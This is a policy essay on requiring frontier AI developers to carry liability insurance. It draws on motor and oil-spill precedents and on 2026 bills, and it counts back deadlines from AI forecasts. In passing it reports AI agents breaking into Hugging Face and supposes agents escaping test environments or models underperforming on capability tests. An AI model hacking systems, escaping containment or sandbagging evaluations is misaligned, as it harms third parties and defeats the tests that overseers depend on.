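In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling new technologies. Early on, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the technology's effects to control it well. Later the effects are clear, but by then businesses and customers depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Trout calls frontier AI a classic case of this problem.

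In 2020, a legislature could have required language-model developers to carry insurance with little opposition. It would probably have written the law around offensive or false text, and insurers could have excluded damage from agents that break into computer networks because nobody would have noticed the gap. In 2026, legislators know about such agents, but some of the companies they would regulate are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

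The dilemma suggests comparing how hard each mistake would be to undo, though it doesn't show that either choice is better. A badly chosen minimum looks easier to correct than a catastrophe, which favours acting early, but only if legislators actually correct their mistakes.

### How long earlier requirements took

| Hazard | What prompted the duty | When the duty began | Delay | State of the insurance market |
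|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents, Massachusetts | Injured people going unpaid; no single event | 1 January 1927 | About 8 years from the first bills | Insurers already sold motor policies |
| Nuclear power, US | Companies' reluctance to build without protection | 1957 | None; it came before the first private plant | New insurance pools offered $60m |
| Terrorism, US | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | November 2002 | 14 months | Insurers had recently withdrawn |
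| Oil spills from tankers, US | Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | 28 December 1994 | 5 years 9 months | Shipowners' mutuals sold cover but refused to guarantee it |

The terrorism requirement applied to insurers and came quickly, partly because they had sold the same cover until the year before. Of the four requirements, only the nuclear one came before the harm. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the motor and oil-spill requirements show in some detail what causes delay and what happens when insurers object.

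#### Motor insurance in Massachusetts

Massachusetts was the first state to require all motorists to carry insurance. Other states' laws applied mainly to vehicles that carried passengers for hire, according to *Compulsory Automobile Insurance [Discussion]*, a comment in an actuarial journal.

Two Massachusetts bills in 1919 would have required everyone registering a motor vehicle to show insurance or a bond. The attorney general and the insurance commissioner recommended a compulsory insurance law in January 1920, but the legislature didn't pass one, as Blanchard recounts in *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*. The next commission warned that compulsory insurance might increase the number of injuries. It proposed giving injured people a legal claim on the car that hit them, but that bill failed too. A third inquiry supported compulsory insurance in January 1925.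 The legislature passed its bill that year, and the requirement took effect on 1 January 1927.

From then on, anyone registering a car had to show an insurer's certificate of cover for $5,000 per injured person and $10,000 per accident. Owners could offer a bond or a $5,000 deposit instead, but hardly any did. The law also included the rule Faure and Li recommend for AI, that an insurer must pay victims even if the policyholder has broken the contract.

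Massachusetts had very little information when its insurance commissioner set the first rates on 1 September 1926, because there was no experience of a compulsory law to draw on, according to Constable's *Massachusetts Compulsory Automobile Liability Insurance*. That May, the president of the actuaries' professional society had given a speech on the problems ahead, which Constable's earlier paper, *Compulsory Automobile Insurance* (1927), describes as pessimistic. The system still started on time, but insurers had years of claims from voluntary motor policies, far more than AI insurers have.

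The law was harder to change than to introduce. A special commission recommended "some striking changes" in 1930. After a dispute over premiums, the legislature held an extra session in autumn 1931 specifically to amend the Act. Members introduced many bills but achieved nothing. By 1936 the legislature had made only two changes that Blanchard thought worth listing, one of which removed injured guest passengers from the compulsory cover. He thought repeal or drastic amendment was highly improbable.

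A flaw in how premiums were set lasted much longer. In the mid-1950s, The Harvard Crimson complained that premiums still did not depend on a driver's accident record, although a new law was due to change this in 1956. A Boston driver paid five times as much as one in Amherst, however carefully either drove. Nearly thirty years after the requirement began, insurers were compensating victims, but drivers had little financial reason to be careful.

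This is good evidence that an early law can lock in a poor design, but waiting also did harm. New York's compulsory system began only in February 1957 and North Carolina's in January 1958, according to *Auto Liability Under Compulsory and Financial Responsibility Laws*. Until then, people hit by uninsured drivers in those states often had nobody to collect from, while Massachusetts had a law that was flawed but could be improved.

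#### Oil spills after the Exxon Valdez

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Shipowners already needed certificates showing they could pay for a spill. The Act raised the amount they had to prove they could pay, and it let claimants demand payment directly from the insurer or other guarantor.

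The Coast Guard proposed detailed rules in September 1991. It put an interim version into effect almost three years later, on 1 July 1994, and set 28 December as the date for the first new certificates (U.S. Coast Guard, 1994). According to Marine Link's *OPA 90 Update*, the interim rule had changed little from the 1991 proposal.

Most of the difficulty came from the insurers. Shipowners bought their pollution cover from mutuals called protection and indemnity clubs, which refused to act as guarantors. West P&I's board repeated in *OPA 90*, a December 1994 notice to members, that it wouldn't submit to direct claims. The Act limited a guarantor's liability to the amount of the guarantee, as Marine Link's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda* explained, but the clubs still refused.

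The United States could refuse entry to a ship without a certificate, so people began to fear a "train wreck" in which oil imports dried up. Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* reported that the Coast Guard's own analysis found other guarantors would be available even without the clubs. The industry strongly disputed this. Nine days before the deadline, Oil & Gas Journal's *Delay Sought for Spill Insurance Rule* (1994) reported that twenty-two oil executives had asked President Clinton for a delay because many tanker owners couldn't get the insurance. A Coast Guard admiral had already told the clubs not to assume that Congress would give in, according to the South China Morning Post.

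The deadline stayed in place, and independent schemes emerged to supply the certificates. West P&I's board told its managers to help members who wanted to trade with the United States. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Gambling with Oil Supply* (1994), which opposed the law, called it reasonably certain that tankers would keep coming. UK P&I Club's *Circular 2/95* (1995) reminded members that old tanker certificates then lapsed unless the owner had submitted new evidence.

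The rule made the deadline easier to keep in two ways. Tankers had to comply first, then tank barges by July 1995, and other ships by December 1997 at the latest. Owners could also use self-insurance or financial guarantees instead of an insurance policy, according to Maritime Reporter (1994).

A firm deadline drew in new sellers after the established insurers had refused, which is encouraging for AI. A refusal before a law takes effect may be partly a bargaining position. But the first new certificates came more than four years after the Act, even though established insurers and a certificate system already existed. The episode also exposes a weakness in plans for a mutual. If AI developers owned their only insurer, they could refuse to let it issue the required policies and then tell Congress that the law was unworkable. One answer would be Trout's threat to force insurers into a pool.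 Another would be to accept other kinds of security, but the developers might then escape outside inspection.

### Staged and triggered requirements

Several proposals try to gain some of the benefits of acting early without imposing a large duty straight away.

#### Reporting first

Allen, who writes for the think tank CSIS, wants the government to start by collecting data on AI incidents. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily to an anonymous database, modelled on one that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. A separate law would require companies to report severe incidents in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.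 Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate, in place before the next major incident.

Allen argues that companies can share AI incidents more safely than software vulnerabilities. His example is a model that invented a medical code, and a report of that is no use to an attacker. But a report that an agent found a new way out of its test environment would be useful to an attacker, and an insurer covering catastrophes most needs to hear about incidents like that.

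Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest preparing for AI disasters that haven't happened yet by adapting an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the market must take part. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would be cheap, and it could begin before anyone sold catastrophic AI cover. But these exercises estimate only the cost of an event, and insurers also need to know how likely it is to set a premium.

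The larger danger is that legislators stop at reporting. A database could run for years without giving any developer's victims a dollar.

#### Cover that rises with capability

Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A law might first require $300 million in coverage, roughly what OpenAI has reportedly obtained, and raise that to $2 billion once tests showed that a model could attack a power grid without human help. Developers could buy the first policies soon, and insurers would have engineers inside the laboratories before the larger policies became mandatory.

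The oil-spill rule also varied the required amount, but by the size of the ship. At $1,500 per gross ton, the rate in one of Maritime Reporter's examples, a 10,000-ton vessel needed $15 million. An owner knows a ship's tonnage years in advance, and it doesn't change between voyages. A model's capabilities become clear only during or after training, and test results depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try. A developer would save money if its model did badly on them. One training run could also move a developer from the lowest requirement to the highest within months, while insurers might need years to provide the extra cover.

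#### A duty that starts at a trigger

Winter and Bullock recommend considering "if-then" rules, which legislators pass now but which apply only once a defined event occurs. An article published by LawAI, written by people who generally disagree about AI regulation, presents this as a bargain in which those who want regulation agree to wait and their opponents commit in law to accepting it later. Without that commitment, a promise to regulate in future isn't very believable.

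The article proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect once AI can cheaply do the work of complying with it. In its example, a law restricting exports of risky models would take effect after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated tool that could identify those models with error rates of no more than 1%, for at most $10,000 a test. The article argues that AI that can't yet do such compliance work is likely to pose less risk, at least where the risk grows with general capability. It acknowledges that a Secretary who opposed the law could delay it by never making the finding.

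An insurance requirement would need a different trigger, because the main obstacle is the supply of cover rather than paperwork. If the duty began once insurers offered $2 billion of cover, insurers and developers could postpone it by not making a deal. If it began when a model showed a dangerous capability, insurers would start preparing only when victims already needed the cover. A law could instead start the duty when the trigger was met or on a fixed date, whichever came first. Massachusetts and the Coast Guard used fixed dates, which gave companies a deadline to prepare for. But, as LawAI notes, nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so any date could be too early or too late.

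#### A backstop prepared in advance

Allen proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses but delay putting it into effect until the government has collected incident data and identified which losses insurers exclude. He cites a proposal from a group led by AIUC in which about $500 million of private cover would pay first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with federal money covering only losses above that.

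He also wants Congress to define in advance what counts as an insured catastrophe, because unclear wording can delay payment for years. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and its dispute with insurers over an "act of war" exclusion ended only in January 2024.

A government backstop for losses can make developers and insurers less careful even if it never pays out, so Allen is too generous in arguing that it will cost nothing if the private market copes. The staging could also fail if Congress prepares a bill and never returns to it, or passes it just after a disaster, when the industry would be asking for help and there would be little time to insist on conditions.

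#### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparing to regulate well later. They call for more reporting, protection for whistleblowers, better testing, stronger security at AI companies and a large reserve of expert staff. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify this spending even if any given measure has a 95% chance of wasting the money.

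The government could prepare for an insurance requirement by hiring people who understand both insurance and AI, drafting standard policy wording, and letting an agency update the definition of a frontier developer without a new statute. This would make the law easier to correct, which would deal with much of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and the technology is hard to control once it is widely used.

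It could fail if governments don't hire the experts, since AI companies can pay many times a government salary, or if officials misuse their new powers. Winter and Bullock take the risk of misuse seriously, and cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic over a defence contract as an example of a government using powers meant for emergencies against a company because of its position in a negotiation. They would rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they leave broad new emergency powers off their list.

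For insurance, the main gap is that preparing the government doesn't prepare insurers. Even if officials had the data, the staff and a finished draft of the law, insurers would still need to hire engineers, raise capital and agree terms with developers after the law passed. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if very powerful AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. If a government waited until then to require insurance, developers could reach that point with no more cover than they have today.

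## Bills, laws and the political openings for a requirement

The European Parliament voted for compulsory AI insurance in 2020. Since then, several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and a detailed bill is before Congress, but no published account of these measures describes them as requiring developers to buy insurance.

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a proposal has its best chance when officials regard some condition as a problem they should deal with, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and organised interests. These conditions usually develop separately, so they line up only for brief periods, which Kingdon called policy windows. Some windows open on a timetable, such as when a law expires, and others follow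 an accident. Advocates rarely have time to design anything once a window opens, so the proposal that passes tends to be one already written.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because almost any new law looks like the product of a window. But it helps show what was missing each time an insurance requirement might have passed.

### The European Parliament's proposal

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Parliament's draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. Everyone harmed by the same operation of a system would have had to share the capped amount, so if a system killed ten people, their families would have received €200,000 each.

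Insurers could easily have supplied policies of that size, but €2 million is roughly a thousandth of the minimum Trout proposes for frontier developers. No insurer would hire engineers to inspect a frontier model just to sell a €2 million policy.

In Kingdon's terms, the Parliament had a finished proposal and the votes, but very few people had yet suffered the kind of harm it addressed. The Parliament also couldn't introduce the law, because only the Commission can do that. The Commission's 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, left compulsory insurance for a later review, and the Commission abandoned the directive in early 2025.

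### How insurance dropped out in California

Insurance came up again in 2025 in the draft report that Weil and Arnold criticised, from the working group that advised California's governor on frontier AI. Sen. Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, put a different idea into law, independent evaluation of AI systems. A press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, credits the working group with recommending it.

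The legislative record shows that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although Weil wrote on 29 July that it had failed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official text, now Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same signing date. *SB 813* (2026) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, shows that the bill was still under consideration four weeks before Weil wrote. The Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August.

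Weil may have meant an earlier version, which did disappear. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, that version would have let private bodies certify AI systems and might have protected certified developers in court. The enacted law is much weaker. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO), and it doesn't require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses a market-rate fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

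The law therefore still has developers pay the IVOs that assess them, the feature Weil dislikes most, but it drops the liability shield he thought made this worse. It does not require the developer or the IVO to carry insurance.

### What the state laws and the leading federal bill require

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement or offer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Sets up a list of qualified IVOs | Voluntary |
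| Connecticut SB 5 (IVO pilot) | Law | Lets the state approve up to five IVOs | Certification that helps a company in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Compulsory independent audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Developers adopt a risk-management framework and report safety breaches | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Duties that increase with a developer's size | Annual audits, plus an IVO for the largest developers |

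Weil describes Connecticut's pilot as the furthest any state has gone with IVOs. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Illinois law differs from California's and New York's mainly in its audits. The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027* summarises the RAISE Act. Insurers could use the reports and audits these laws produce, but none of the laws gives victims anyone new to collect compensation from.

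The FRONTIER Act comes closest to having a structure that could accommodate an insurance requirement. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer,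 with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to retain an IVO that could see its unredacted records at any time.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. The laboratory in the earlier example, which did costly research but sold nothing, would therefore be exempt from the audits.

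Weil argued in July that connecting this system to insurance would take only an amendment. The bill does contain several parts that an insurance requirement would need. It defines the developers, creates a register of them, and sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Its penalties would also be large enough to enforce a requirement. They run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored the law for a year could owe $365 million, while a $2 billion policy might cost $120 million to $200 million.

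But an amendment would still have to set the amount of cover, bar exclusions and decide whether captives count. The policy would also need a liability to cover, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't create one. Under the bill, an IVO could lose its licence if it failed to point out that the models it assessed were badly protected, but it wouldn't owe victims anything. IAPP reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft gave IVOs a liability shield, which put it even further from Weil's model.

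The July bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. A state law that only required $2 billion of cover would fall outside all three areas. If the state also required the insurer to inspect the developer, the developer could argue that the inspection counts as outside verification. If a court agreed, it would remove the inspection requirement but leave the cover for victims in place.

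Trahan has since changed this part to let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to a summary of the new version she released on 19 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would give states more freedom to require insurance, but Weil's suggested amendment depended on the bill having support from both parties.

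### Bills that would create the liability

Other members of Congress are working on liability. In March 2026 Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). On 7 October Trahan announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

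The AI Agent Accountability Act from Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is narrower. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Hawley has compared AI companies to manufacturers that must pay whenever a faulty product hurts someone. But his bill's standard is close to negligence, and has the same problems of proof, because a victim would have to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable.

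The criminal part would do little for an insurance requirement, because insurers generally can't pay a customer's criminal penalties. The civil part could matter more, even if the law never mentioned insurance, because insurers would have a real claim to study if a court held a developer liable for a break-in by its agent.

### The openings of 2026 and 2027

#### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, giving Congress an example of harm to a company that had not agreed to bear the risk. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) criticized most officials for treating the breach as a lesson instead of a reason for new rules, and described Obernolte's bill as the best chance of a stronger response.

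Obernolte and Trahan could act within days because they had published their draft in early June, before the breach. This fits Kingdon's account well. Their draft used IVOs, so the breach helped the case for them. Weil argued for insurance in an essay published a week after OpenAI's role became public, but the essay had no statutory text.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, another that would ask the government's standards institute for guidelines on tracking AI agents, and a planned ban on superintelligent AI. Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published a framework in October. Its six areas include safety standards, testing and transparency, but not insurance, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier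 AI*.

The congressional calendar limited the time available for the bill. In mid-September, WLRN noted, the House had one working week left before a recess that lasted until after the elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the start of December.

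#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the accord at a Senate hearing the next day. The White House had called it "morally binding", and he said companies could stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

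The accord might help a later insurance law by getting companies used to an outside auditor, whose findings an insurer could use. Unlike an insurer, the auditor would have no money at risk. The accord could also make a law less likely, because officials who want to avoid regulation can now say they have dealt with the problem.

#### The share offerings

Anthropic filed for its stock market debut in October, and OpenAI also plans to sell shares. Companies selling shares have to tell investors what could go wrong. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic's filing lists existential risks to humanity among its risk factors. Such a disclosure makes it hard for a company to argue later that legislators are imagining the danger. The October opinion piece in Common Dreams proposed using the offerings as leverage by postponing them until Congress acts.

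Investors are unlikely to create the requirement by themselves. To protect the value of their shares from lawsuits, they might press a developer to buy well over OpenAI's $300 million of cover, but they have no more reason than the developer to insure against losses beyond its assets. A share offering is also a one-off event, so legislators who want to attach a condition to it need the text ready before the shares go on sale.

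#### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from before the campaign in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

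This is the largest change in the politics so far, but it isn't enough to pass a law over the president's objection. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to find four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax and has repeatedly rejected new regulation. His administration has nevertheless embraced legal liability, as Eastland reported. An insurance requirement might therefore have a better chance if presented as a way to ensure companies can pay what courts order, rather than as new safety rules. Hawley's support for liability suggests that some Republicans would listen to that argument. This is still a guess, because neither Hawley nor the administration has endorsed compulsory insurance.

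Democrats also disagree among themselves. Advocates told The New Republic that Trahan's bill could do harm by overriding stronger state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had declined to rule out a special AI panel, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

Committee jurisdiction matters even more for insurance than for other AI policy. According to Saxena, Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page June draft into 11 bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. A full insurance requirement would probably involve at least three. The Judiciary Committee handles liability, the Financial Services Committee handles insurance, and the Energy and Commerce Committee has the bill that defines frontier developers. If only one of the three acted,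 Congress could pass a duty to insure without new liability, or new liability without a duty to insure.

States have less of this problem because they already write most tort law and supervise insurers. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. A large state could pass both halves of a requirement in one bill. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

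#### The renewal of terrorism insurance

The most predictable opening is the expiry of the federal terrorism insurance programme at the end of 2027, because Congress has to decide before then whether to renew it. The committees responsible will already be discussing how much of the losses insurers can bear and what the government should pay above that, and Allen wants Congress to answer the same questions for AI.

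The programme covers only events that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so damage to a power grid by an AI agent that escaped from a test wouldn't qualify. Congress could add a separate section for AI catastrophes, but property owners and insurers who depend on the existing programme might resist anything that could delay its renewal. A backstop alone also wouldn't make developers buy cover.

### What stands in the way

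#### Federal attempts to override state laws

The technology industry and the Trump administration have spent more than a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

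None of these steps is a statute, and their legal force is doubtful. Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an executive order alone can't block state laws. Butler isn't neutral, since he runs the privacy group that has opposed each attempt at preemption, but the Senate vote also suggests that Congress didn't want to grant that power.

A weak legal threat can still affect what a state passes. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 even though CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. Using its own assumptions, CCIA estimates that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue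 it expects from faster adoption of AI.

#### Industry money and competition with China

Butler says that AI companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees in 2025. The New Republic reports that committees linked to the industry spent millions against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who championed the RAISE Act, and that he lost his primary for Congress. His defeat could make other legislators cautious, even though it doesn't prove that the money decided the race. An insurance requirement would also cost developers more each year than the reporting duties that Bores supported.

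Many Republicans also worry that regulation would help China catch up. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes Hawley's position as a shift from that of many colleagues, who stress staying competitive. The objection is fairly weak against a requirement to carry a $2 billion policy, because the premium would be a fraction of a percent of Anthropic's revenue. It is much stronger against a requirement too large for any insurer to cover, because American developers might have to stop while Chinese developers continued.

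#### Where the developers stand

Leading developers have asked for some regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN. Anthropic has also written its own bill, which would require the government to go to court to block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic described its bill to reporters as "sensible policies", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Published descriptions of the bill mention no duty to insure.

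On liability, however, OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would limit what developers owe for catastrophic harm, Tech Newsday reported. A developer can sincerely want both safety rules and limited liability, but if it got both, there would be little liability for required insurance to cover.

Weil says that some developers are open to well-designed government requirements, and the insurer Testudo has said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Neither statement commits a company to supporting a legal duty to carry insurance.

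Trout thinks a mutual owned by the developers would work best, but it would need competing laboratories to cooperate closely, which antitrust law may hinder. Hawley, the most prominent Republican supporter of AI liability, told the September hearing that he opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies, any role for them in writing the rules, and any further "colluding". He might therefore vote against such a mutual, even though he is the senator most likely to support making developers pay.

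#### Where the insurers stand

Insurers and brokers have argued in public mainly about exclusions from ordinary policies. AIUC, which would gain customers from a requirement, led the group that proposed the layered backstop Allen cites.

The sponsor of an insurance bill needs someone to testify that insurers can provide the cover. In 1957 the nuclear insurance pools offered $60 million, and legislators built a law around that amount. Nobody has made a comparable offer for AI, and insurers have mentioned terms to Trout only in private conversations. If a group of insurers put those terms in writing, an insurance requirement would be much closer to the finished proposal that Kingdon thought was needed when a policy window opens. But insurers have little reason to do that work until there is a bill that would create customers for them, and a sponsor would find such a bill hard to defend without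 their offer.

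## Indicators that the opportunity to act is closing

A legislature has three deadlines for requiring insurance. The hazard deadline is the last date on which it could pass a law and still have cover in force before dangerous systems exist. The supply deadline is the last date on which insurers could start preparing and still have policies to sell when the requirement begins. The political deadline is the last date on which enough legislators would vote for the law.

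These dates can fall in any order. If dangerous systems arrive in 2032 but a sympathetic majority loses power in 2029, the political deadline may come first. If the systems arrive in 2028, there may not be enough votes until later, after an accident. The supply deadline can fall before the law passes. If insurers needed three years to prepare and the law gave them 18 months' notice, they would have to start work 18 months before the vote, when they had no customers to prepare for.

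### Counting back from a forecast

Anyone with a date for the hazard can calculate the hazard deadline:

hazard deadline = arrival of the dangerous system − delay before the law takes effect − time to build insurance capacity

Illinois allowed about 18 months between passing its law and the start of compulsory audits, which is a reasonable guide to the delay for an insurance requirement. Nobody knows how long insurers would need to build capacity. If we assume they need another year, the law has to pass 30 months before the hazard, or 18 months before it if insurers can do all their preparation while the law is pending.

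Forecasters disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, reports in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that in April 2026 one of its leaders, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November the group's forecasters expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

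Other forecasts are much later. In July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that its experts' median forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050, conditional on its arrival before 2100.

| Forecast event | Forecast date | Law needed by, with 30 months | Law needed by, with 18 months |
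|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Start of 2026 | Start of 2027 |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | April 2030 | April 2031 |
| Artificial general intelligence | Start of 2050 | Mid-2047 | Mid-2048 |

The dates differ partly because they refer to different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could stop needing human programmers years before AI reaches that level.

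The event an insurer would worry about is the arrival of a model that can cause more damage than its developer can pay for, and that is not one of these events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before AI had reached any of these milestones, so the calculation is useful only for larger catastrophes that models like those agents can't yet cause.

A median forecast puts half the probability on earlier dates, so a legislature that just met the deadline would still have an even chance of being late. The lead time is uncertain too. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 52 months before tanker owners needed their new certificates, and a lead time that long would move the deadline for the Metaculus date from April 2030 to June 2028.

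### How close the dangerous systems are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. If this length doubles every four months, the difference between 5 and 66 hours is about 15 months of progress, half the lead time in the calculation above. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

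METR's study of Anthropic provides the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to data on Anthropic's training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused it.

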